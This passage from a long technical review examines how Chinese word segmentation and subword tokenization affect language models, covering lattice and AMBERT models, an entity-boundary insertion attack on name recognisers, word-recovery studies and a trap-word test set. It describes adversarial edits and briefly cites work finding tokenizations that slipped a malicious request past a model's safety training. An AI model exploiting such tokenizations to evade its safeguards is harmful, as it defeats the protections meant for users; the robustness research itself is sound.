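One sentence contains 东莞台协会长, "president of the Taiwan Association in Dongguan". The characters 协会长 form an overlapping ambiguity because 会 could belong to 协会, "association", or 会长, "president". The correct division is 协 / 会长, with 协 as an abbreviation of "association". The segmenter kept all three characters together, and the word-based model found only two separate places, Dongguan and Taiwan. The character-based model grouped 协会 together and included 会 in the organisation's name, leaving 长 on its own. The lattice model found the right name. But this character-based model also received the segmenter's labels as extra input, which may have contributed to its mistake.

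The LSTM's changing structure made it hard to process texts in parallel on graphics processors. *FLAT* (2020) replaced the LSTM with a Transformer, the type of network used in BERT, and labeled each character and word with its start and end positions.

In *Lattice-BERT*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a general-purpose model on characters and words together, using a dictionary of 102,000 words. BERT learns by predicting hidden text, but if the character 研 were hidden while the word 研究 ("research") stayed visible, the model could copy the answer. They therefore hid all the overlapping characters and words in a stretch of text together. Each stretch runs between neighbouring critical points, which are the gaps between characters that no dictionary word crosses.

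On 11 language tasks, Lattice-BERT scored an average of 1.5 points higher than a similar character-based BERT that used whole word masking. It also made 25% fewer errors in which the predicted name contained the correct one or was part of it. The extra words increased training computation by 48%.

The sentence 研究生活很充实 ("research life is very fulfilling") shows how the model uses overlapping words that cannot both be correct. The correct division begins 研究 / 生活 ("research / life"), but the first three characters also form 研究生 ("graduate student"). Before training on a specific task, the model gave considerable attention to both 研究 and 研究生. Training it to recognise names greatly reduced its attention to 研究生, but after it was trained to classify news titles, 研究生 was still among the words it gave the most attention. Lai and colleagues see this as useful, since even a false word can give a clue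 to the topic.

The same flexibility could be a weakness on misleading text. In a lattice model, any dictionary word created by a joining edit enters the input automatically, even if a segmenter would not have chosen it. The network has to learn to ignore that word, but a classifier may not learn to do so if false words usually help on ordinary text. A splitting edit would remove the intended word but leave its unchanged characters available. Neither Zhang and Yang nor Lai and colleagues tested their models on text edited to mislead them.

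AMBERT processes characters and words separately, with one encoder (the part of the network that calculates vectors) for characters and another for words from an ordinary segmenter. The encoders share most of their parameters, and a classifier receives both outputs. The table compares AMBERT with single-input models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same text.

| Model | Average accuracy on six classification tasks (%) | Exact answers on CMRC2018 (%) |
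|---|---|---|
| Characters | 71.90 | 71.50 |
| Words | 73.72 | 41.30 |
| AMBERT | 74.67 | 73.25 |

The word-based model did better than the character-based one on classification, contrary to what Meng and colleagues had found with earlier networks. Having much more training text may have made vectors for rare words easier to learn, though the word-based model also had more parameters. On CMRC2018, where a model must copy an exact answer from a passage, the word-based model did far worse, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that inaccurate segmentation was the cause. The development data support this, because the word-based model's answers still overlapped well with the correct ones (an F1 of 81.9, against 85.6 for characters). It had usually found the right part of the passage but often returned the wrong beginning or end.

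One example in the AMBERT paper closely resembles a joining edit. A test sentence contains 巴罗格式的讲坛 ("a baroque-style pulpit"), which spells "baroque" as 巴罗格 instead of the usual 巴洛克. The segmenter joined the last character of the unusual spelling to 式 ("style"), producing 巴 / 罗 / 格式 (格式 means "format"). The word-based model then failed to recognise that a church with a more refined baroque pulpit has a baroque-style pulpit, while the character-based model and AMBERT answered correctly. In another example, the character-based model treated "only hit those who face us" as implying "beat to death those who face us", but the models that received 打死 ("beat to death") as a word did not. These cases suggest that each kind of input can make up for errors in the other, but two examples are too few to tell how often this would protect AMBERT from an attacker.

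### An attack on the edges of names

*Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2024) describes an attack on models that find names. The attack exploits the models' reliance on the first and last parts of a name, which are single characters in Chinese and usually words in English. Hiding the first or last character of a Chinese name lowered one model's confidence in the correct label by an average of 18.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for characters in the middle.

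The attack copies the first or last part of a name and inserts it elsewhere in the sentence. For example, it changes "His name is Paul Fischer" to "Fischer his name is Paul Fischer", and the model then no longer recognises Paul Fischer as a person. It tries each name and position until it succeeds. It does not insert anything within two tokens of an existing name, because the addition could form a different name and change the correct answer.

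Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes labels more than two tokens away from the insertion, or if the inserted token's label changes when they hide the original name. The second outcome suggests that the model had wrongly connected the inserted token with the original name. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which the attack succeeded. The third model was MacBERT-large for Chinese and DeBERTa-large for English.

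| Test set | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, MSRA | 91.2 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| Chinese, OntoNotes | 85.5 | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| English, OntoNotes | 73.2 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| English, WNUT | 57.1 | 67.1 | 56.1 |

These figures are hard to interpret because the second outcome can occur even if the model labels every part of the attacked sentence correctly. Yang and colleagues also report the share of individual names that could cause the first outcome, a changed label elsewhere. On OntoNotes, this was 55% to 61% of the Chinese names and 15% to 22% of the English ones. The difference between the languages was not consistent across datasets, as the figures were 37% to 47% on the Chinese MSRA set and 41% to 55% on WNUT, an English set of unusual names.

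The Chinese sentences were also about twice as long as the English ones and contained more names, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. Yang and colleagues did not investigate how much it matters that the inserted token is a single character in Chinese but a whole word in English.

The experiment confirms that adding one character can change how a character-based model labels names elsewhere in a sentence. But Yang and colleagues did not check whether the model had formed a false word, and English models made similar errors even though spaces already separate English words. The attack therefore seems to exploit a more general dependence on the edges of names, which makes it weaker evidence than ERAS of internal segmentation errors. The insertions are also conspicuous. When Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate fluency from 0 to 100, the attacked Chinese sentences received average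 scores of 59.8 and 66.2.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the models less dependent on these edges by randomly hiding the first and last parts of names during training. On Chinese OntoNotes, hiding them half the time barely changed the attack's success rate, from 85.5% to 85.4%. Hiding them 80% of the time lowered it to 71.5%, but F1 on ordinary text fell from 85.0 to 63.0. Training on a mixture of original and attacked sentences worked better. It lowered F1 by only 0.9 points, but the attack still succeeded on 77.7% of sentences.

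## The case that large subword models recover words from an unusual division

Meng and colleagues would drop the segmenter, while Li and Hao would teach a character-based model where words begin and end. A third view is that a large language model needs neither remedy, because it can work out the words even when the text is divided in an unfamiliar way. If so, moving a word boundary should do little harm by itself. Most large models read subword tokens, so researchers have tested this view by changing how a text is divided into those tokens.

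### How a tokenizer divides Chinese

Nine of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared use byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method. Training usually starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A common Chinese character takes three bytes. The algorithm merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the training text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To divide a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. Some merges rebuild characters from their bytes, and others join characters into longer strings.

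The order in which a tokenizer learned its merges determines how it resolves overlapping ambiguities. If it learned to merge 美 with 国 before it learned to merge 国 with 会, it will divide 美国会 as 美国 / 会, because the first merge has already used 国. With the opposite order, it would return 美 / 国会. Like maximum matching, the procedure does not use the meaning of the sentence.

The unigram method instead starts with a very large set of candidate pieces, gives each a probability, and removes those whose absence least reduces the probability of the training text. It then divides a text into the pieces whose probabilities have the highest product, much as jieba does with words.

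Both methods select pieces mainly by frequency, so a frequent word tends to become one token and a rarer word tends to be split into several. In English, most tokenizers do not merge across spaces, so each token stays inside one word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a token may also contain the end of one word and the start of the next.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, measured the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model, on Chinese Wikipedia. Its tokens averaged 3.84 bytes, or about 1.3 characters, and 64% of them were single characters. Many Chinese words have only one character, so this doesn't mean that the tokenizer splits most words. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the older Qwen-3 tokenizer used 1.21 tokens per Chinese word and split 16% of words. GPT-2's tokenizer, built for English, used 3.54 and split 82%. Developers can also limit token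 length. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer whose Chinese pieces have at most five characters, compared with the software's default limit of 16.

Unicode has 97,680 positions for the Chinese characters used in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, according to *Bit-level BPE* (2025). That is too many for most vocabularies to list, but a tokenizer that includes all 256 bytes can fall back on them to spell any character it has no token for. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that this happens for about 0.2% of tokens in Qwen3.8, mostly in rare Chinese characters, emoji and scripts that the vocabulary does not cover. With this fallback, an edit that breaks a word never produces the "unknown" symbol that badly hurt word-based models. The model receives shorter tokens instead, most of which are characters common in its training data.

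### Many tokenizations of one text

A vocabulary usually allows many divisions of the same text. The tokenizer outputs the canonical tokenization, and any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same text is a non-canonical tokenization. If a vocabulary contains 图书馆 ("library"), 图书 ("books") and the three single characters, the word has three tokenizations: 图书馆, 图书 / 馆 and 图 / 书 / 馆. If each character can also be split into three byte tokens, the word has 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 tokenizations.

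To choose one at random, a program first counts the ways of finishing the text from each gap. Let N(i) be that number for gap i, with N = 1 at the end of the text. Then

N(i) = sum of N(j), over all tokens that run from gap i to gap j.

Starting at the beginning, the program moves from gap i to gap j by taking the token between them with probability N(j)/N(i). Multiplying these fractions along a path cancels everything except 1/N(start), so every tokenization is equally likely.

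Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, used this procedure to split canonical tokens into smaller ones. They also divided the whole text into single characters. They gave both kinds of split text to three instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to answer requests. None had extra training on unusual tokenizations.

Across 20 mostly English benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept on average 93.4% of its usual score when the input was tokenized randomly and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models with higher usual scores also kept a larger share of them.

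Zheng and colleagues tested Chinese only on Qwen, because the other two models they tested do not officially support it. When they divided the text into characters, Qwen's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on Chinese MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and from 78.8% to 76.8% on Chinese GSM (school arithmetic problems), which is five fewer correct answers out of 250. Qwen lost 7.3 and 8.5 points on the English counterparts of these tests.

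These losses are small, but the Chinese test is also much milder. If Qwen3.8 is a rough guide to its predecessor, dividing Chinese into characters makes the input only about 1.3 times as long and leaves most tokens unchanged. Dividing English into letters makes it more than four times as long. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy generally declined as the pieces became finer, so Chinese should lose less accuracy for this reason alone.

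The pieces must also be familiar, so a model that handles single characters well may still do badly with pieces it has rarely seen. Zhang and colleagues removed every token longer than one byte from Qwen3.8 and left the rest of the network unchanged. Before any retraining, the modified model scored 3.02 bits per byte on Chinese text (lower is better), while the original scored about 0.78. Some of this gap arose because the modified model had to produce bytes as well as read them. But the original model had also seen few Chinese characters as bytes, since 99.4% of those in ordinary text never reach it in that form. After training on 4.77 GB of text, the byte model scored 0.74.

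Zheng and colleagues also asked where the tolerance comes from. Given English text divided into letters, models without instruction tuning produced misspelled nonsense, but some of it was on topic, so they had apparently understood the words. Asked to repeat a word divided into letters, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But when given a misspelled word and a correct word in unusual tokens, they identified the misspelled one only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, close to guessing. Zheng and colleagues infer that both versions treat an unusual division as a typing error, and that the base model continues in the same style while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written. This would suggest that instruction tuning matters less for a classifier, which only has to understand the text.

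### Looking for the recovered word

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model given separate characters first puts the words back together, rather than reasoning from the characters throughout. They call this process word recovery.

Their method relies on the model's input table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. When the model reads "France" as six letters, each letter has its own vector, and every layer recalculates it. Yang and colleagues compared these internal vectors with the whole table at each layer:

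p = softmax(W h),

where h is the internal vector at one letter, W is the input table, and p gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. They kept the five most probable tokens at each position. If the token "France" appeared among them anywhere in the text, they counted it as recovered. The recovery score of a layer is the share of the text's different canonical tokens that pass this test. A stricter version, which looked for each token only at its own letters, gave slightly lower scores and the same overall pattern.

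The table gives the range over four English question-answering benchmarks, taking the best layer for recovery.

| Model | Accuracy lost with single letters (points) | Tokens recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 3.5 to 7.8 | 95.7 to 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51.1 to 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.8 to 35.8 | 55.9 to 71.2 |

All three models rebuilt at least half of the tokens, but the share a model rebuilt is a poor guide to how much accuracy it lost. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Yang and colleagues think that recovery in the early layers matters most, and Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens there. Within a family, larger models recovered more tokens in the early layers and lost less accuracy. On one benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost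 2.3. But Mistral-7B, whose recovery resembled Qwen's, lost 58.4 points, so the families must differ in something besides recovery.

To find out whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues tried to block recovery in two ways. First, they removed the word from the internal vectors at its own letters. If w is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of the word, the operation is

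h → h − (h · w) w,

which deletes the part of h that points along w and keeps the rest. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from an early layer onwards, and little when they started late. This fits a model that rebuilds words early, uses them, and then no longer needs them. However, Yang and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove an unrelated direction, so some of the loss could come from disturbing the vectors at all. They also took w from the model's output table, which in Qwen2.5-7B is separate from the input table they had used to detect the words.

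The second method blocked attention between letters of the same token, so that the model could not combine information from them. Blocking it from the early layers onwards again hurt accuracy much more than starting late, and blocking it in the first five layers alone lowered the recovery scores. When asked for the capital of France in single letters, a model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability fell to 0.18, while Rome received 0.17 and Berlin 0.12. This example suggests that the model could still process the question as one about a capital, but could no longer reliably identify the country.

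All of these experiments used English benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues say their analysis does not cover multilingual tokenization. Two-letter tokens had recovery scores of 0.83 to 0.89 in the three models, while in Qwen the score fell to 0.39 for tokens of five or more letters. Chinese words could be easier to recover because they are short. But Chinese characters, unlike letters, usually have their own meanings, so the figures may not carry over. The nearest Chinese evidence is the earlier finding that the middle layers of character-based BERT contain much of the information needed to mark word boundaries.

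### Unequal robustness across languages

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the behavioural test on six tasks in 27 languages, including Chinese. Their random tokenizations could also contain tokens that cross a canonical boundary, whereas Zheng and colleagues only split tokens. The table shows the share of its usual score that each model lost on average.

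| Model | Random tokenization (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B-It | 9.9 | 20.9 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. To rule out longer input as the only cause, Ghosh and Jyothi reran a multilingual set of science questions with random tokenizations almost exactly as long as the canonical one. The scores below appear to be Qwen3-8B's.

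| Language | Canonical | 0–5% shorter | 0–5% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.90 | 87.38 | 86.69 |
| English | 88.00 | – | 87.90 |
| German | 83.00 | 76.72 | 81.50 |
| Arabic | 78.30 | 74.73 | 73.00 |
| Hungarian | 78.90 | 73.33 | 71.10 |
| Basque | 45.60 | 40.75 | 41.10 |

Chinese was among the most stable languages, losing 0.2 points in one column and gaining 0.5 in the other. The shorter tokenizations are more interesting because they must have joined characters across a canonical boundary somewhere, since only splitting canonical tokens always produces a longer division. The column for shorter tokenizations may cover fewer questions, though, because not every text has one, and many languages have no entry there.

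Another analysis predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly when the text was divided into tokens at random. For Chinese, a correct answer with the canonical division multiplied the odds by about 112, compared with 30 for English and 9 for Basque, so the model's Chinese answers seldom depended on the division. Chinese, Japanese and Korean also held up better than most languages when Ghosh and Jyothi used the models' internal vectors to match sentences with their translations.

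Ghosh and Jyothi explain the differences between languages mainly by the number of tokens per word. An unusual division tends to reduce accuracy more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. The pattern also appeared within Chinese, where one extra token per word reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 62%. They do not say how they counted Chinese words, and that count depends on a segmenter.

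Ghosh and Jyothi consider the number of possible tokenizations only for a few languages that they left out of the main comparison. Qwen's tokenizer already divides Gujarati almost into single characters, so a sentence has on average about 13 possible tokenizations, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's. On the science questions in Gujarati, random tokenization lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2. When a text has few possible tokenizations, the experiment can hardly change the input, so a small loss is weak evidence about the model. Ghosh and Jyothi do not give this count for Chinese, but the same doubt applies there to a lesser degree, because a two-character token can be split in only one place.

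Training Qwen3-8B on varied tokenizations made it better at the task but hardly less sensitive to how the text was divided. Ghosh and Jyothi trained the model on English questions, presenting each one in 30 different or repeated tokenizations. With the most varied set, average accuracy across languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random tokenizations and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical ones. The share of accuracy lost to random tokenization was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after.

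### What changes when an attacker edits the text

In all of these tests, the experimenter keeps the text x the same and gives the model a chosen sequence of tokens for it. The model's answers are then compared with its answers to T(x), the canonical tokenization of x. An attacker can usually submit only text, so the model receives T(x′), the canonical tokenization of the edited text x′.

When an experimenter divides 舒服 ("comfortable") into 舒 / 服, both characters are still there, and the model only has to combine them to recover the word. When an attacker writes 舒伏, the model has to detect that the second character is wrong and infer which one belongs there.

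Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in English in *From Tokens to Words*. They took words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially into two to five pieces. In the best layer, the internal vector at the last piece was closest to the original word more than 80% of the time. The rate fell to about 40% when they instead swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted one or inserted one, and let the tokenizer divide the misspelled word. Three other models showed a similar trend. The loss could be greater in Chinese, since one wrong character is often half the word.

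Large Chinese models have information about pronunciation that could help them recover the original word. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the original Qwen3.8 correctly picked which of four characters sounded the same as a given one 96.5% of the time. In principle, it could use the sound of 伏 to recover 服. But those questions were directly about pronunciation, and a model may not use this information when it classifies a review.

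Inserting a zero-width Unicode character, which readers cannot see, inside a word comes close to imposing a division, because it normally prevents the tokenizer from joining the two sides. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this on Chinese questions with their 14 one-billion-parameter models. On average, accuracy rose by 1%, though the model with Qwen-3's tokenizer lost 11% and the one with GPT-2's lost 13%. The test started from only 40 questions, so these differences may be largely noise, but the results don't suggest that an invisible split seriously harms most models' accuracy.

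The tests also average over divisions that nobody chose to mislead the model. Ghosh and Jyothi cite an English study by Geh and colleagues, who searched for harmful tokenizations and found some that got a malicious request past a model's safety training without changing the text. So a few divisions could do a lot of harm even if the average loss is small.

Recovering words also doesn't guarantee recovering the right ones. The score used by Yang and colleagues counts the canonical tokens among the five most probable candidates and ignores the other candidates. In 学生留心机处理友人, where the real word is 心机 ("guile"), a model could recover both 心机 and the false 留心 ("take note of") from the same three characters. If 心机 were the canonical token, that model would still get full marks.

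## Whether joining two words does more harm than splitting one

Nearly all tests of word recovery split words into smaller pieces, which large models can usually put back together. When a token crosses a true word boundary, the model receives a wrong word as a single unit and has to take it apart. If large models can do that just as easily, moving a boundary should hardly affect them. Otherwise, Li and Hao's warning about false words applies to subword models too.

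### Why a join could be worse

*Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence 多吃葡萄牙会疼, "eating lots of grapes makes your teeth hurt". The words 葡萄 ("grapes") and 牙 ("tooth") are separate here, but together they spell 葡萄牙, "Portugal". If the tokenizer returns its token for Portugal, the model starts with a vector for Portugal and none for grapes or teeth. To understand the sentence, it must have learned which characters make up that token and work out from the context that they belong to two words. If the tokenizer returns 葡 / 萄 / 牙 instead, none of the tokens stands for a wrong word.

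Neither joining nor splitting words removes information, because both token sequences spell the same text. The harm depends on whether the model knows how its tokens are spelled. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites some researchers who argue that tokenization hides the characters inside a token, and others who find that models, especially large ones, learn them anyway.

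A token that crosses a word boundary does not always contain a wrong word. 是一个 ("is a") joins 是 ("is") to 一个 ("a") and keeps both meanings. But in 海参加工 ("sea cucumber processing"), the token 参加 ("take part") would combine the end of 海参 ("sea cucumber") with the start of 加工 ("processing"). This splits both words as well as joining parts of them, so an error on this phrase is not evidence that joining words does more harm than splitting them.

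Splitting words may hurt performance too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally did better on inputs in which the tokenizer split no words. But inputs that are long or use rare words are more likely to contain a split word, and they could be harder even without the split.

### A test built from misleading tokens

Wang and colleagues built the Adversarial Dataset for Tokenizer to test whether misleading tokens lead to wrong answers. Each item has a sentence containing a trap word, a vocabulary token that crosses a true word boundary, and a question about that part of the sentence. For the hand-made Chinese items, they took 11 tokens from each of four models' vocabularies and wrote a sentence around each token, making 44 sentences.

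In one item, Xiao Ming works in a 海参加工作坊, and the question is where he works. The correct division is 海参 / 加工 / 作坊, "sea cucumber processing workshop". But the phrase also contains 参加 ("take part") and 工作 ("work"), which together mean "to start a job".

Suppose a BPE tokenizer learned to merge 工作 first, then 参加, 加工, 海参 and 作坊. This is plausible, since "work" and "take part" are far more common than "sea cucumber". Starting from single characters, it would proceed as follows:

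- start: 海 / 参 / 加 / 工 / 作 / 坊
- merge 工 and 作: 海 / 参 / 加 / 工作 / 坊
- merge 参 and 加: 海 / 参加 / 工作 / 坊

The other merges can no longer apply, because each uses a character that is already part of 工作 or 参加. Maximum matching would divide the phrase correctly in either direction if its dictionary lists the three real words. A frequency segmenter probably would too, because the correct division has three words and the wrong one has four. Both would probably fail on 葡萄牙, where the false word is longer than either real one.

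Wang and colleagues also generated items automatically from the 24,953 Chinese tokens in Qwen-7B's vocabulary. A program searched for pairs of tokens ab and cd for which bc is also a token. Each letter stands for one or more characters, except that either a or d may be empty. Any non-empty a or d also had to be a token, abcd could not be one, and the trap bc could not begin or end with a stop character (typically a very common grammatical word). The search found 1,764,692 pairs, about 0.28% of all possible pairs.

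They drew 8,000 of these pairs at random and had GPT-4 write a sentence and a question for each, with instructions to make the question tempt people to confuse the real words with the trap. For 老虎机 ("slot machine") and 会觉得 ("would feel"), the trap was 机会 ("opportunity"). GPT-4 wrote that someone would feel very lucky if he won on the slot machine, and asked what he would feel after winning what.

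Qwen-7B then answered the questions. Wang and colleagues kept an item only if the trap word appeared as a token in both the sentence and the answer. Three rounds of this left 894 items, and a manual check reduced them to 231.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The figures for the first five models come from copies that the researchers ran on their own machines.

| Model | 44 hand-made items | 231 automatic items |
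|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 97.73 | 67.53 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 93.18 | 63.64 |
| Yi-34B | 84.09 | 38.96 |
| Qwen-7B | 90.91 | 80.09 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.55 | 40.26 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.36 | 42.86 |
| GPT-4 | 50.00 | 38.53 |
| GPT-4o | 61.36 | 32.47 |
| Qwen2.5-max | 88.64 | 32.47 |
| moonshot-v1-8k | 72.73 | 25.97 |
| step-1-8k | 54.55 | 25.97 |
| ERNIE-3.5-8K | 63.64 | 22.08 |

### What the error rates measure

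These rates are much higher than one should expect on ordinary text, or even on randomly chosen traps. An item passed the filter only if Qwen-7B repeated the trap word, so Qwen-7B's 80.09% largely results from the selection. Only about one pair in nine produced an item that passed. Selection probably affected the hand-made items too, since each of the four models that supplied the vocabularies got all 11 of its own items wrong.

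The hand-made set is also small, with only 44 items. GPT-4o missed 27 of them and GPT-4 missed 22. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models had not solved the problem, but a difference of five items is too small to support that, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on the automatic set. Even if the 44 items were a random sample of such sentences, GPT-4o's true error rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 75%. Results also varied between runs. Qwen-7B missed 185 of the automatic items on the researchers' machines but 160 through an online service.

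The scoring is also flawed, because Wang and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it contains the trap word, and some correct answers do. The rule works for a sentence in which 中 ("among") comes before 国企 ("state-owned companies") and creates the trap 中国 ("China"), because a correct answer needs only 国企. But the correct answer to the question about Xiao Ming is 海参加工作坊, which contains the trap word 参加. They presumably marked such answers by eye. A model can also answer correctly by copying the phrase without understanding it.

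Some of the sentences would probably mislead people too. In one item, a leader prefers 于经理 ("Manager Yu") to Manager Wang for a job. The surname 于 follows 倾向 ("incline"), and 倾向于 is the usual expression for "lean towards", so many readers would think the leader prefers "the manager". Wang and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

Most importantly, they did not give any model the same sentence with the correct tokens, so a wrong answer may be due to either the tokens or the wording. Li and Hao's character-based classifiers also reacted to false words, even though no tokenizer had joined the characters.

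The comparison between Qwen-7B and Qwen1.5-72B is more informative, because both use the same Chinese vocabulary. The larger model missed half as many of the automatic items. Wang and colleagues found that both models had received the same wrong tokens on the items that only the larger model answered correctly. A wrong token therefore does not always lead to a wrong answer, and a large model can sometimes recover from both joins and splits. The size of the improvement is less certain, because items chosen for Qwen-7B's failures would make almost any other model look better. On the hand-made items, Qwen-7B missed 40 and Qwen1.5-72B missed 35.

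These models are all old now, and their successors appear to have no published results on this test. Studies of newer models have mostly measured whether they notice ambiguity. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* tested Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models on 5,712 sentences and phrases, some of which had two possible grammatical structures. When the models had to answer yes or no immediately, the best one was right 62.7% of the time, while always answering "unambiguous" would have scored 57.7%. Letting the models reason step by step improved most of the results.

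Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on their own sentences in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*. DeepSeek-R1 was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a small classifier trained for the task. They also found that models tend to settle confidently on one meaning. This could also be a problem when tokens are misleading, but their categories of ambiguity cover word meanings, grammar and speakers' intentions, not word boundaries.

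### Tokens that cross word boundaries in ordinary text

Chinese models regularly process tokens that cross word boundaries. Xu and colleagues split 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia entries into words with jieba and counted how many of the word boundaries fell inside a token.

| Tokenizer | Word boundaries inside a token (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 14.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 |
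| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 |

The number of Chinese tokens in a vocabulary does not explain the differences, as Llama 3 has 4,301 and Hunyuan has 45,131. Some of the mismatches must come from jieba's errors and conventions. Xu and colleagues do not say how many of the tokens contain a wrong word, such as 参加 in the sea cucumber phrase. Their Chinese examples, such as 是一个, join whole words.

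They then measured what happens when a prompt stops at a word boundary inside such a token. They asked a model to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. For the sentence 它是一个群岛 ("it is an archipelago"), Qwen3-32B completed the repetition correctly when given only 它 ("it"). When given 它是 ("it is"), the model continued with 群岛 ("archipelago") and left out 一个 ("an").

The model behaves this way because it normally sees 是一个 as one token in training, so a separate 是 is evidence that 一个 does not come next. In 2,304 such cases, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 93.92% of the time when the prompt ended before the token, but only 15.36% of the time when the prompt ended inside the token. Ending inside the token made the correct next token about 1,800 times less probable on average, if the reported figures use natural logarithms.

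This harm comes from an unexpected split. In the condition with 93.92% accuracy, the model had to write the tokens that cross a word boundary, and it nearly always did so correctly. Crossing a boundary therefore does not seem harmful in itself, at least when the token is familiar and keeps the meaning of its words.

The experiment also tests how models write text, whereas a classifier mainly has to understand it. Xu and colleagues say their result complements Zheng and colleagues' finding that models can read text divided in unusual ways. The problem rarely arises in chat, because special markers separate the user's message from the reply. It could affect a classifier that works by having a model complete a sentence such as "this review is", but an attacker who controls only the review cannot choose where that sentence ends.

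Larger models did no better on this test and often did worse, possibly because they had learned the tokenizer's regularities more thoroughly. But the problem can be fixed without retraining. One method removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model write a continuation that begins with the removed text. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the Chinese cases from 15.36% to 99.08%. Another, ByteSampler, considers every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt and reached 100%.

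### Noise and the length of tokens

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that allow an indirect comparison, because some of the models' tokenizers split almost every Chinese word while others keep most words whole. The researchers suggest that tokenizers with whole-word tokens are more vulnerable to noise.

The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost on Chinese questions with two kinds of noise. Keyboard errors replace a character with one that sounds similar or is typed with nearby keys. Recognition errors imitate the mistakes of software that reads printed text.

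| Tokenizer | Chinese words split (%) | Loss from keyboard errors (%) | Loss from recognition errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 98 | 11 | 11 |
| TokenMonster | 97 | 16 | 26 |
| Phi-3 | 97 | 22 | 22 |
| XGLM | 87 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-2 | 82 | 27 | 23 |
| Comma | 58 | 17 | 10 |
| mBERT | 55 | 14 | 20 |
| Tekken | 41 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2 | 35 | 19 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 | 40 |
| Gemma-2 | 21 | 19 | 29 |
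| Aya | 18 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen-3 | 16 | 11 | 25 |
| BLOOM | 13 | 11 | 11 |

The Chinese results do not support the suggestion. ByT5 splits the most words and BLOOM the fewest, yet their scores fell by the same amount. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the share of words split and the drop in score is about 0.1 for keyboard errors and −0.2 for recognition errors, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. The test is also small. It has 485 Chinese examples across 18 kinds of change, or about 27 each, so a single question can shift a result by roughly four points.

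Model size seems to matter more for noise. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer. Under noise in the four non-English languages, the 300-million-parameter model lost 26% of its accuracy, the 1-billion-parameter model 24%, and the 7-billion-parameter model 14%. When only the random starting values of the 1-billion-parameter model were changed, its accuracy loss ranged from 24% to 29%, so the two smaller models are indistinguishable, but the largest probably did better. This agrees with the improvement from Qwen-7B to Qwen1.5-72B.

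Altıntaş and colleagues tested the effect of removing visible boundaries by writing the Chinese questions in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, with and without a space after every syllable. The models lost 60% of their accuracy on average with the spaces and 53% without them, so running the syllables together apparently did no further harm. But with spaces the models got only about 37% of the questions right, and guessing among four answers would give 25%, so there was little accuracy left to lose.

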